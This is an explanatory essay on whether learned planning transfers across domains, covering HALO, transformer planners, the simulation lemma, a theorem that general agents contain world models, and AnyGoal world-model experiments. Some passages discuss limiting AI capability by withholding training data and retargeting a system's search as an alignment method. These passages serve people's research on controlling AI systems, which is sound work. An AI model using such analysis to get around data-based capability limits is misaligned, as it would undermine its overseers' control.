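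Ngo doubted that these abilities come together. He thought AI systems might do very useful intellectual work, including scientific research, well before they had a strong tendency to pursue large-scale goals in the world. He was also wary of relying so heavily on abstract ideas about goal-directed agents, and asked what those ideas had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky thought the ideas described what all effective planning has in common.

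The Moon landing is a case of wide transfer, but we can't tell from it which component transferred. Rocket engineers spent years studying physics and learned a great deal from failed tests, so someone who locates generality in the learning procedure can describe the same history as a general learner receiving new data. The landing supports Yudkowsky's reading in particular only if humans' existing planning skills reduced how much physics and engineering they had to learn, and nobody can rerun history without those skills to check.

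### Where the two views part

Both sides think planning requires a model, and johnswentworth counts building one as a separate part of problem-solving. They disagree about whether learning to plan in one domain reduces what a system must learn in the next.

One can state this as a quantity. Let n(B) be the amount of data about domain B that a learner needs to reach some level of success there, and let n(B | A) be the amount it needs if it has already learned to plan in domain A. The saving is

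S = 1 − n(B | A) / n(B)

If a learner needs 1,000 recorded runs in B from scratch but only 400 after practice in A, that practice cuts the data needed by 60%. Both sides would expect a reduction when A and B have facts in common, as two office buildings do. They disagree about pairs such as chess and chemical synthesis, where hardly any facts carry over. Even there, a reduction might come from general improvements in prediction. A fair test would therefore include a second copy of the learner that had practised predicting events in A but never planned there. If the copy that had planned needed less data in B than the second copy, the difference would be due to planning.

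If practice in other subjects reduces the data a learner needs, the size of that reduction matters to anyone who limits a system by limiting its data. Suppose an engineer removes 95% of the data on a subject. The remaining 5% is too little for a learner that needs 10% to become competent, but it is enough if practice elsewhere has cut that requirement to 4%.

### Two tests from 2026

*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skill at managing a planning process carries over to new domains. In its system, HALO, language models translate a task described in ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for specifying the objects, the available actions with their conditions and effects, the starting state and the goal. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, then searches for a plan, and another program checks whether the plan works. If it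 doesn't, an *orchestrator* picks one of 21 agents to make a repair, such as correcting the syntax or adding a missing fact about the starting state. The cycle repeats up to ten times.

The orchestrator is a language model with 8 billion parameters, and it is the only part that Mangannavar and colleagues trained. They had a stronger model do the same job on problems from 11 domains and kept the runs that ended in a valid plan. They then trained the small model to imitate the choices in those runs, using 12,000 to 15,000 examples. Fixed rules handle about a third of the choices, those where the right agent is obvious.

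To test transfer, they left out four of the 11 domains, retrained the orchestrator on the other seven and compared its success on the two groups. Success on the held-out domains was at most about 5 percentage points lower than on the familiar ones for tasks in the style of PlanBench (a collection that includes block-stacking and delivery puzzles), and at most about 8 points lower for classical planning problems. The largest drops came in "mystery blocksworld" and "obfuscated deceptive logistics", whose wording differs sharply from the training examples.

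The result is good evidence that knowing which repair to try next is partly independent of the domain. It is weak evidence about search, because Fast Downward does the searching, and its programmers designed it to work in any domain described in PDDL. The four domains were also new only in the sense that the orchestrator's extra training left them out. The language models in HALO had already learned from large amounts of text, which probably included descriptions of Blocksworld, a puzzle that planning researchers have used for decades. And because the comparison is between familiar and new domains, not between a trained and an untrained orchestrator, we can't tell how much training on seven domains helped with the other four.

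HALO was also limited by its search budget, which had little to do with learning. Fast Downward exhausted that budget on some long problems, and no choice of repair agent could help. More computing might have let HALO solve more of these problems without new data.

In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) give the trained network a more direct part in the search. They trained small transformers from scratch, so these models had not been trained on ordinary text. Each model works in a loop with an external memory. At every step, it reads one instruction and writes its results and any new instructions to the memory.

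One of these models carries out depth-first search in mazes, following a path to its end and then going back to the latest junction with an untried branch. The model receives a drawing of the maze in text characters, with the current position and the path so far marked. It writes a new drawing for each legal next step, and the external memory keeps the drawings the search has yet to explore. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained it on 120 mazes, and it failed one of 450 searches in 45 new ones. Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model about 778 times as large, failed every search when they prompted it to do the same job.

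In all of those mazes, exactly one path connects any two points. The model did not generalise to open maps, where many paths can lead to the same place, though Futuhi and Sturtevant give no failure rate. They attribute this partly to the algorithm, which keeps no list of all the places it has visited and so can explore the same place repeatedly. A hand-written version would have the same problem. They also say that the network had not learned a sufficiently general model of maps from its training mazes, which fits the view that reach depends on data. The network mostly predicts how the maze will look after each move, while the external memory and a fixed order of directions determine where the search goes next, so the experiment tests a learned world model as much as a learned search.

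A separately trained model rearranges stacks of blocks. After training on 500 problems of each size, it solved every test problem with up to 40 blocks. With only five training problems per size, it solved 94% of the problems with six blocks and none with 40. The model also failed when Futuhi and Sturtevant changed one block's number to one absent from its training data. A person who could stack 40 numbered blocks would hardly struggle with a new number, so this model falls well short of general-purpose search. But the failure may only show that an unfamiliar symbol has no meaning for a network trained from scratch, and a model trained on ordinary text might have succeeded.

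The study's best support for the search view comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a pile of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Moving the n − 1 disks is a smaller version of the same problem and is solved the same way, much as the post on general-purpose search describes.

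Futuhi and Sturtevant withheld some individual steps from training. The model solved an average of 92% of the puzzles with 1 to 15 disks when 5% of the steps were withheld, and 41% when half were. Most failures involved unfamiliar disk numbers or instruction numbers, and the model typically made arithmetic mistakes in tracking the next instruction. When a separate module did the arithmetic, the model solved every puzzle. The number of training steps it needed then grew in proportion to the number of disks, n, although the solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks.

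A small network can therefore learn a recursive planning procedure that produces plans far longer than its list of training examples. Futuhi and Sturtevant wrote the training steps to follow that procedure, so the network did not discover it. They also trained a separate model for each kind of puzzle, so they did not test whether learning one puzzle reduces the data needed for another. Neither study measured the saving S, and these experiments do not settle the main dispute.

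### The view that the parts can't be separated

Both sides assume that a system contains a distinct planner and world model. This is true of MuZero and Fast Downward, where programmers wrote the search as separate code. A third view is that capable neural networks have no separable planner. Training rewards good outputs regardless of which parts of the network produce them, so knowledge of a subject and skill at choosing actions in it may develop together in the same parameters.

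The block-stacking model is a small example. It always uses the same strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal stack. A single network picks the next move and predicts the resulting stack, and it never compares two plans. It still takes a goal and returns a plan that works, so it meets a narrow version of the definition of general-purpose search. Oliver Sourbut, another commenter on johnswentworth's post, thought that definition too broad for a similar reason, since it seemed to include fixed formulas for fitting a line to data. He would reserve the word "search" for procedures that propose options and weigh them. A network could contain thousands of fixed strategies like this one and produce outputs that look like a planner's.

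If large networks work this way, the argument that generality lies in the learning procedure needs revision. Its comparison of systems with the same search and different world models no longer applies, because the systems would not share a search. The data would still determine what a given learning procedure produces, but that would include planning ability as well as knowledge. Leaving chemistry out of the data would therefore remove practice at planning in chemistry as well as the facts. But checking the data for chemical facts would not be enough, because records of people debugging software or organising a business might teach habits that become useful in chemistry as soon as the system learns a few facts.

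The view that search is a general skill would have to change too. johnswentworth suggests that people might align an AI system by finding its search process and giving that process a different goal. If there were no process they could find and retarget, this wouldn't work, and engineers would also lose the simplest way to restrict search. They can give MuZero fewer simulations per move, but limiting how long a language model may reason affects its use of knowledge as well as its planning.

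The third view is hard to establish for large networks, because researchers who find no planner inside one may lack the right tools. A single system may also have some parts that contain a planner and others that don't, as in HALO, where language models with no obvious internal planner write problems for a conventional planner. But the dispute about transfer doesn't depend on identifying a planner inside a system, because researchers can measure how much data the system needs in a new domain with and without earlier practice at planning.

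## What theory says about model error and planning

Both sides of the dispute about transfer accept that a planner needs a usable model of its domain. How accurate the model must be is partly a mathematical question, and the standard answer in reinforcement learning is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. The lemma leads to a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by planning in a learned model instead of the real environment.

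### The simulation lemma

Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and R at every step. Its model has the rewards exactly right but the transitions slightly wrong. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the true probability that action a in situation s leads to s′, and M(s′ | s, a) for the model's prediction. The transition error is at most e if, for every situation and every action,

Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − M(s′ | s, a)| ≤ e

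where the sum runs over all possible next situations. Misplaced probability counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it turns up, so e = 0.02 means that the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability. The largest possible error is 2.

Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead has weight gᵗ, where the discount g lies between 0 and 1. If no single reward exceeds R, the total can't exceed R + gR + g²R + … = R/(1−g).

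Now fix a policy. Let V(s) be the total reward that it can expect from situation s in the real environment, and V_M(s) the total it can expect in the model. Each is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V(s) = r + g Σ P(s′) V(s′)

V_M(s) = r + g Σ M(s′) V_M(s′)

Subtracting one line from the other gives

V(s) − V_M(s) = g Σ [P(s′) − M(s′)] V(s′) + g Σ M(s′) [V(s′) − V_M(s′)]

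Let D be the largest gap between V and V_M in any situation. The sum containing P − M is at most (e/2) · R/(1−g), since the model has misplaced at most e/2 of the probability and no two situations differ in value by more than R/(1−g). The other sum is an average of gaps, so it is at most D. Therefore

D ≤ g·e·R / (2(1−g)) + g·D, which rearranges to D ≤ g·e·R / (2(1−g)²)

A planner picks the policy that does best in the model. The model may undervalue the truly best policy by up to D and overvalue the chosen one by up to D, so the chosen policy falls short by at most 2D:

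loss ≤ g·e·R / (1−g)²

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the same constants for R = 1, including the doubling. If the model's rewards were also slightly wrong, the bound would gain a term that grows only in proportion to 1/(1−g).

### Why longer horizons need better models

When e = 0.02 and R = 1, setting g = 0.9 makes the highest possible total 10 and the bound on the loss 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.01 = 1.8. With g = 0.99, the highest possible total is 100 and the bound is 0.99 × 0.02 / 0.0001 = 198. An agent can't lose more than 100 in this second case, so the bound gives no information about the loss.

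The effective horizon, 1/(1−g), is roughly the number of steps over which reward still matters. It is 10 steps in the first calculation and 100 in the second. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the loss from model error grows with the square of the effective horizon. One of the two factors in that square comes from the reward at stake, which also grows with the horizon. The bound is g·e/(1−g) as a share of the highest possible total reward. To keep that share at 18% when g rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the model's error e has to fall by a factor of about 11, from 0.02 to about 0.0018.

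Part of the trouble at g = 0.99 comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr show that the usual argument adds e to the bound on the difference between the real and predicted distributions at every step, without limit. With e = 0.02, this bound reaches 4 after 200 steps, although two distributions can differ by at most 2. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the distributions still overlap. At least 99% of the overlap remains after each step, which leaves at least about 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and 13% after 200. Their bound on D is the best possible, and it never exceeds the highest possible total. But for g = 0.99 it is 49.7, and doubling it to cover planning gives 99.5 out of 100, which is hardly more useful than 198.

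Small errors can also cause large losses over a long horizon. Suppose the courier robot earns 1 per step until it breaks down. At low speed it never breaks down, and at high speed it breaks down on 2% of steps. Its model predicts 1% for both speeds, so e = 0.02. The two speeds look equally good in the model, and the planner might pick the high one. With g = 0.9, that choice loses 1.5 out of a possible 10. With g = 0.99, it loses 66 out of 100, because the robot usually breaks down before it can collect most of the reward.

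Total absolute difference heavily penalizes small errors by models that predict a single outcome. If a model predicts that a robot arm will be one millimetre from its actual position, all of its probability is on the wrong outcome and e = 2. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a version of the bound for deterministic environments that measures error by distance. It holds only if g times the factor by which one step can enlarge an existing error is below 1. If each step can enlarge an error by 5%, the product is 0.945 for g = 0.9, so the bound applies, but it is about 1.04 for g = 0.99, so this version gives no bound.

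The lemma's premise is also demanding because e has to cover every action in every situation, including those that nobody recorded. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) relaxes this by counting errors only in the situations that the policy visits when it runs inside the model. The 2022 survey also gives a version that measures error over the training data, which engineers can estimate in practice, and adds a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. A planner that stays close to logged behaviour keeps most of the guarantee. But planning is useful largely because it finds courses of action that nobody logged, and for those the extra term can be much larger than the rest of the bound.

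### Good plans from poor models

The simulation lemma implies that an accurate model is enough for good plans, but not that a poor model will lead to bad ones.

Suppose the courier never slips, but its model predicts that it will stay where it is on 30% of its moves. The error is 0.6, and for g = 0.9 the bound on the loss is 54, even though the largest possible loss is 10. The courier still chooses the best moves, because the model makes every trip look slower than it is but heading straight for the goal still looks better than any detour. A planner needs the right ranking of plans, and a model with large errors can still provide it.

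*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) states that a planner that estimates the value of every option to within ε will pick the best one whenever that option leads the runner-up by more than 2ε. If the planner gets its estimates by simulating H steps, and all values lie between 0 and 1, ε is at most H times the probability its model misplaces per step, plus the error in judging the final situation. For example, with 20 steps, 0.5% misplaced per step and a judging error of 0.05, ε is at most 0.15, so the planner is certain to pick the best option if that option leads by more than 0.3.

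The same guarantee holds for a system that estimates values directly and simulates nothing, and in that case the formula doesn't include the horizon H. Long-term problems may still be hard, because accurate estimates of distant results may be hard to learn. The system is also tied to one way of scoring results, much as a trained MuZero has no value estimates for keeping its queen. But the guarantee shows that a system can make good choices without a step-by-step world model.

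Withholding data from a system may well make its model worse. The simulation lemma then no longer guarantees that the system will plan well, but the system still might. To guarantee that withholding data limits what a system can do, an engineer needs a result showing that a system can't plan well without the relevant knowledge.

### What competence implies about knowledge

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that does well enough at a wide range of many-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

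The environment has a finite number of situations and at least two actions. The agent sees its situation completely and can get from any situation to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. An agent is any rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A simple goal requires some situation or action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, such as collecting a parcel, delivering it and returning to the charger. A goal can also include alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine or finds an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence, so the parcel goal has depth 3.

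The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has to meet a regret condition, which compares it with the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × highest chance that any agent could have

If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time. Let p be the true probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can question the agent can work out an estimate p̂ from its choices, with

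|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose the door between rooms 3 and 4 sticks, and the observer wants to know the probability p that going east from room 3 works. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet either by moving west first and then getting through the door at most k times in 100 attempts, or by moving east first and then getting through more than k times in 100 attempts. There is no time limit, and the robot can always return to room 3 for another attempt, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin.

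The robot's first move shows which bet it has taken. If the door usually opens, a competent robot bets on more than 10 openings when k is 10, and on 95 or fewer when k is 95. The observer raises k until the robot changes its bet, which happens near 100p, so a change at 70 means p is about 0.7. A robot with δ above zero may change a little early or late, but only where the two bets have fairly similar chances of winning. A goal with one hundred attempts has depth 201, and with δ = 0.2 and p = 0.7, the formula puts the estimate within about 0.05 of the true value.

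Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best achievable success rate, but it would still reveal p = 0.7 to within 0.05 if it met the condition at depth 2,001. For rare events, the error can exceed the probability itself. When p = 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 101 may leave an error of almost 0.005. Under the theorem, a competent agent may therefore know little about unlikely accidents.

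People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 to support the claim that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem could be a rule that takes the same action in every situation. Their own theorem recovers the actual transition probabilities.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues show that the theorem doesn't extend to an agent whose every goal must come true immediately after its first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no limits on any transition probability, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely. Their proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't learn the probabilities from the choices. In other environments,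 the choices do reveal the best action for each immediate goal, but that is much less information than a model that could support long plans would contain.

A single long-term goal may require little knowledge too. A fixed policy for reaching room 12 specifies one of two directions in each of twelve rooms, so it contains at most 12 bits of information, too few to determine 22 transition probabilities with any precision. The theorem depends on the variety of goals as well as their depth.

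### Testing the recovery of a model

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Every group of agents did as badly as possible on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the error, but the average error still shrank as goals got deeper, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

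Deeper questions reduced the error less when agents had less training data. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, going from depth 10 to depth 600 cut the error by more than half, from 0.066 to 0.031. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because the deeper questions more accurately recovered the agents' own mistaken beliefs.

These agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure could not access. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether agents without an explicit model have learned an implicit one.

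### Bounding capability without finding a planner

Read backwards, the theorem limits capability. If the available information leaves some transition probability uncertain, no agent can be sure of doing well at all deep goals. Suppose nothing in the data or in the learner's assumptions can settle a transition with p = 0.5 to better than 0.1. Solving the formula for n gives

n ≤ 1 + 2 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.1²) ≈ 56.6

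for δ = 0.1. No learner could then guarantee 90% of the best success rate on every goal deeper than 56. Better search wouldn't help, because the missing ingredient is information. Richens and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about real environments. An agent can only generalise to long tasks as far as it can learn how the world works, and where past data are not enough it has to learn by interacting.

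This bound doesn't require a separable planner. The theorem takes only the agent's choices as input, so it covers a system that searches explicitly, a network in which knowledge and planning are intertwined, and a huge table of responses. That is a considerable advantage if the parts of large networks turn out to be inseparable, because applying the bound requires accounting for the information going in but not finding a search process inside the network.

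The theorem also suggests that limiting an agent's training tasks may not limit what it can do. The proof requires competence at only n either-or goals, and a model good enough for those goals could in principle support any other goal in the same environment. A developer who trained a robot only on harmless errands might therefore give it the knowledge needed for harmful ones. The theorem supports restricting information about the environment, but not restricting the list of tasks.

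### What the assumptions leave out

The most serious gap for safety is that the theorem covers only generally competent agents. An agent that is excellent at one dangerous goal and useless at the rest fails the regret condition, so the theorem sets no minimum on the knowledge it needs. The proof also uses odd goals that require hundreds of attempts at the same transition and have no deadline.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, so nothing it does is irreversible, whereas many of the outcomes people worry about are irreversible. Richens and colleagues distinguish new goals from new environments. An agent could be optimal for every goal in one building without knowing which features of the building cause which, but they argue that it would need that causal knowledge to cope with a changed environment. So the theorem does not explain how a system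 transfers its skill from Go to chess.

The theorem also assumes that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the full state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, but δ has to be below one half for agents that may randomise. An agent that knows nothing could toss a coin to choose between two opposite bets and win half the time, which is at least half the best possible rate. Cifuentes also uses goals that offer a choice between only two sequences, whereas the original proof joins a very large number of them. For agents that never randomise, these simpler goals also make the error shrink faster.

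The extension to hidden situations is weaker than it sounds. It defines goals by the true situation, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that saw nothing useful could be optimal without knowing its environment. Once the agent in his proof has placed its bet, moving at random is also an optimal way to pursue the proof's goals, because delay carries no penalty. He thinks adding one might make the result false.

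Nobody has shown that a language model meets the regret condition in an environment of this kind. For language models, the theorem supports a general expectation that broad, long-range competence requires a lot of knowledge about the world, but it doesn't yet provide a number that a developer could use.

### What the data leave undecided

The simulation lemma takes a model's error as given, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues takes an agent's competence as given. Neither gives the error that a learner will make where it has no data. The data don't determine this error either, because models that agree on every case in the data can differ everywhere else.

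The old logs contain 14 of the 22 moves between neighbouring rooms in the courier's building. If each of the other 8 could lead to any of the 12 rooms, then 12⁸, or about 430 million, different models fit the logs perfectly. If all of these models were equally likely to be true, the no-free-lunch theorems would apply, and every learner would on average predict one in twelve of the unlogged moves correctly. The "east adds one" rule predicts all 8 correctly in the actual building, entirely because of its inductive bias.

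More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because even a million more trips through rooms 1 to 8 wouldn't rule out any of the 430 million models. The usual check, testing the model on held-back data, wouldn't help either. Suppose one model predicts a ninth room and another predicts a stairwell. Both pass every test that engineers can build from the logs, but for the move east from room 8, one has an error of 0 and the other has the maximum error of 2.

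A capability bound calculated from the logs alone can be too low. If the robot turned out to be good at deep goals across all twelve rooms, its policy would contain information about the eight unlogged moves. That information would have come from the learner's assumptions, from earlier training that shaped those assumptions, or from a lucky guess.

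## Experiments that keep the planner and change the model or its data

Experiments can show how well real learning procedures cope with incomplete data. The cleanest design changes one component of a planning system and leaves the others alone. If a company replaced only the courier robot's logs and the robot then served more orders, the improvement would have to come from the data. If the company had also replaced the route search, nobody could tell which change had helped.

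The missing-door experiment by Sobal and colleagues kept the planner the same and changed only the recordings. Researchers can also keep a trained model and its planner and change only the goal. If the planner fails but would have reached the new goal with an accurate model, the failure suggests that the model is at fault. They can also apply several learning procedures to the same data to test whether the planner's reach stays the same.

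### Early tests on MuZero

MuZero's search, networks and training data all shape one another, so changing one at a time is hard. Hamrick and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the contribution of each in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They found that search helped mainly during training, by producing more informative games and better targets for the policy. In most of their domains, searching at test time did little better than following the learned policy. They also let agents search in the real simulator instead of the learned model, and varied the number of training mazes in a game like Pac-Man. They concluded that planning alone is not enough for strong generalisation.

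Anand and colleagues (2021) found in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* that planning, more varied training levels and an extra prediction objective all helped MuZero with new levels of familiar video games. The same measures helped less consistently with new robot-arm tasks.

For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the real rewards. The predictions got worse the more the way of playing differed from the one that produced the training games. MuZero's search partly avoids this problem because it favours actions that the learned policy rates highly, for which the model is more accurate. Without that guidance,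 search failed in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

The learned policy therefore saves computation and keeps the search where the training data are good. A new goal may require actions that the old policy rated poorly, and then the search has to use the model where it is least reliable.

### New goals made from familiar parts

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, separated the components more cleanly. They trained world models on recordings of one task, then tested the same models and planner on goals that nobody had pursued in those recordings.

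Each of the four original tasks has one variant that needs only free movement. In TwoRoom, a dot moves between two rooms through a narrow opening, and in its variant, TR-Route, the dot follows a triangular route. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position, and in Avoid-T it goes to a corner without touching the block. In Insert-Peg, an arm puts a peg into a slot, and in Avoid-Peg it moves around the target box without touching the peg. In Cube, a robot picks up a cube and moves it, and in Cube-Hop its gripper travels between points while turning.

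The other four variants involve contact. The Push-T agent has to turn the block upside down over its usual target (Stack-T) or push it away from the target (Antigoal). The arm has to pull the peg out (Extract-Peg), and the robot has to grip the cube by opposite edges instead of its faces (Cube-Diagonal).

A model might fail at a new goal simply because the goal involves positions that it never saw. Nam and colleagues checked for this one factor at a time, where a factor is a quantity such as the block's position, the angle of a joint or the action. Each factor had to pass these tests:

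- At least 99% of its values in the variant lie within the range of the training data. (Angles skip this test, because they wrap around.)
- At least 95% are no further from the training average than the 99th percentile of the training data, with distance adjusted for how the data spread.
- At least 95% lie where the training data are at least as dense as at their own first percentile.

Every factor in all eight variants passed. A further check combined the action and all the factors into one list, with 4 numbers for TwoRoom and 33 for Insert-Peg, and estimated how common each full combination was in the training data. Nam and colleagues chose goals for which many combinations were rare or missing. The missing move east from room 8 in the courier's logs is the same kind of gap. Cube-Diagonal goes somewhat beyond recombination, because the diagonal grip creates a kind of contact absent from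 the training data.

Nam and colleagues tested five models that learn from images. LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM predict a compressed description of the next image, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate the image itself. DINO-WM uses an image encoder that others had already trained on a large collection of pictures. Three further models received the true state from the simulator. For Push-T, that state was ten numbers describing the positions and angles of the block and its target and the position of the agent. These three models don't process images, so their prediction errors must come from what they learned about the effects of actions.

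The planner was the same throughout. It used the same kind of sampling search as LeWorldModel, with 300 sequences of 25 actions in each of 30 rounds. It then carried out all 25 actions and had time to plan once more. Each goal was a situation from 25 steps later in a recording of the variant, so the experiment tests only short plans.

### Success rates with the same planner

The table gives the percentage of goals reached. The last column shows the lowest and highest results among the three models with true states.

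| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom (original)** | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 99–100 |
| TR-Route (free) | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| **Push-T (original)** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 89–93 |
| Avoid-T (free) | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 99–100 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 54–71 |
| Antigoal (contact) | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 76–81 |
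| **Insert-Peg (original)** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 71–74 |
| Avoid-Peg (free) | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 81–92 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17–25 |
| **Cube (original)** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 21–30 |
| Cube-Hop (free) | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 58–95 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 11–19 |

With true states, planning worked at least as well on every free-movement variant as on the original task. It worked worse on every variant with contact, especially Extract-Peg. The models had seen the arm, the peg and the box in similar positions many times, but pulling a peg out combines them differently from putting one in.

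The models that learned from images differed widely. On Avoid-T, Sensorimotor World Model succeeded 85% of the time and LeWorldModel 27%, although both learned from Push-T recordings and share an encoder and predictor design. They differ mainly in what stops their compressed descriptions from becoming uninformative. LeWorldModel's training pushes the descriptions toward a fixed statistical spread. Sensorimotor's training requires that the action can be worked out from the descriptions before and after it, so they have to keep whatever the agent can affect. (Sensorimotor also sees only one past frame where LeWorldModel sees three, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.)

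A drop in success could also mean that the variant is harder than the original task. Running the same planner in the real simulator would have shown how much of the drop comes from the models, but Nam and colleagues report no such run. Their measurements of prediction error provide partial evidence that the models got much worse at predicting contact. For the models with true states, the error over five steps was 70 to 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times as large on Avoid-T. The Stack-T ratios are large partly because the errors on Push-T were so small. The most accurate model had an error of about 0.000005 on Push-T, and 476 times that is only about 0.002. Planning with this model reached 71% of the Stack-T goals.

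Prediction error did not reliably indicate how well a model would plan. On Cube-Hop, Sensorimotor's error over 25 steps was 104 times its error on Cube, yet its success rate rose slightly. On TR-Route, DriftWorld's error was about 1% of its error on TwoRoom, yet its success rate fell from 90% to 73%. Nam and colleagues suggest that prediction errors matter less in free movement because many routes lead to the same place and the planner needs only one of them. Tasks involving contact have fewer workable plans, and on those tasks prediction error and success rate agreed more closely.

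The original Cube task shows that a fixed planner can suit some models better than others. The models with true states reached at most 30% of the goals, while Sensorimotor reached 73% from images. The search scores a plan by the distance between its predicted result and the goal, so it depends on how far apart a model's description places different situations, as well as on what information it contains. Some failures in the table may therefore come from a poor match between model and search.

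### Learning the expert's habits

A world model is supposed to learn what each action does. If its training data come from experts, it can instead learn what the experts usually do, and no test on similar data will reveal the difference.

Suppose an expert always takes the action π(s) in situation s, and let T(s, a) be the real result of taking action a there. Consider a model that ignores the action it is given and predicts

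h(s) = T(s, π(s))

This model has no error on the expert's recordings. If the courier had always gone east from room 3, for example, "room 3 is followed by room 4" would fit the logs perfectly. But the model also predicts room 4 when the planner tests going west. Every plan from room 3 is then predicted to lead to room 4 first, so the search has no basis for separating good first moves from bad ones.

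Testing familiar actions in new combinations exposes the mistake. If going east and going west from room 3 lead to different rooms, a model that ignores the action must be wrong about at least one of them.

Nam and colleagues looked for signs of this shortcut in LeWorldModel. They kept a situation fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine others, and measured how much the model's internal predictions changed. The predictions changed less in regions where the experts' goal left them little choice of action. In Push-T, for instance, an agent far from the block nearly always moves toward it. This fits the habit explanation but doesn't prove it, because sometimes the predictions should barely change when the action does. For example, an agent pressed against a wall stays put whichever way it pushes into it.

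The expert Push-T recordings can't be the whole cause, because the models given true states also trained on them and reached nearly every Avoid-T goal. The recordings were evidently varied enough for a model to learn the effects of free movement. LeWorldModel either didn't learn those effects from images or didn't learn them in a form the planner could use.

### Why contact is harder

Nam and colleagues explain the difference between free movement and contact by how far the effects of an action can be separated. In free space, the next situation is roughly the sum of a part that depends on the current situation and a part that depends on the action:

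next situation = f(situation) + g(action)

A model that has learned g in one place can use it everywhere. But during contact, the effect of a push depends on the agent's position relative to the block, the block's orientation and what the block is resting against, so there may be no single g to learn.

Suppose a robot and a crate stand on different squares of a 100-square floor, and the robot can move in four directions. That makes 100 × 99 × 4 = 39,600 combinations of robot position, crate position and direction. As long as the robot doesn't touch the crate, its next position depends only on where it is and which way it moves, which leaves 400 combinations to learn. A model could learn nearly all of them from recordings in which the crate is always in one corner. The robot could then avoid the crate almost anywhere on the floor, if it can tell when the two would touch. But if the recordings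 only include pushes from the west, the model may learn little about pushes from the north.

Nam and colleagues state the general condition as a proposition. They divide the environment into regimes, such as free motion, contact and grasping. Within each regime, the next value of each factor k depends on only a few inputs. Suppose that training covered those few inputs, and that the model's error in predicting factor k is at most εₖ. Then even for a complete combination that never occurred in training,

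total error ≤ √(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

With three factors and an error of 0.01 in each, the total error is at most about 0.017. The proof is short because it assumes that the model has learned the right mechanism for each factor and recognises which regime it is in. Nam and colleagues present this as one favourable case and don't claim that expert recordings are enough to meet these conditions.

They also didn't test the explanation directly. They checked coverage of single factors and of complete combinations, but the explanation is about groups of some of the factors, such as the block's angle together with the point where the agent touches it. The models may have failed at contact because the training data never covered those groups, or because they learned the wrong mechanism from groups it did cover. An experiment could distinguish these two causes by adding training recordings that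 cover only the missing groups.

If the explanation is right, an engineer can't determine a planner's reach from the list of complete situations in its data, because a dataset could contain no example of a forbidden task and still cover every mechanism the task uses.

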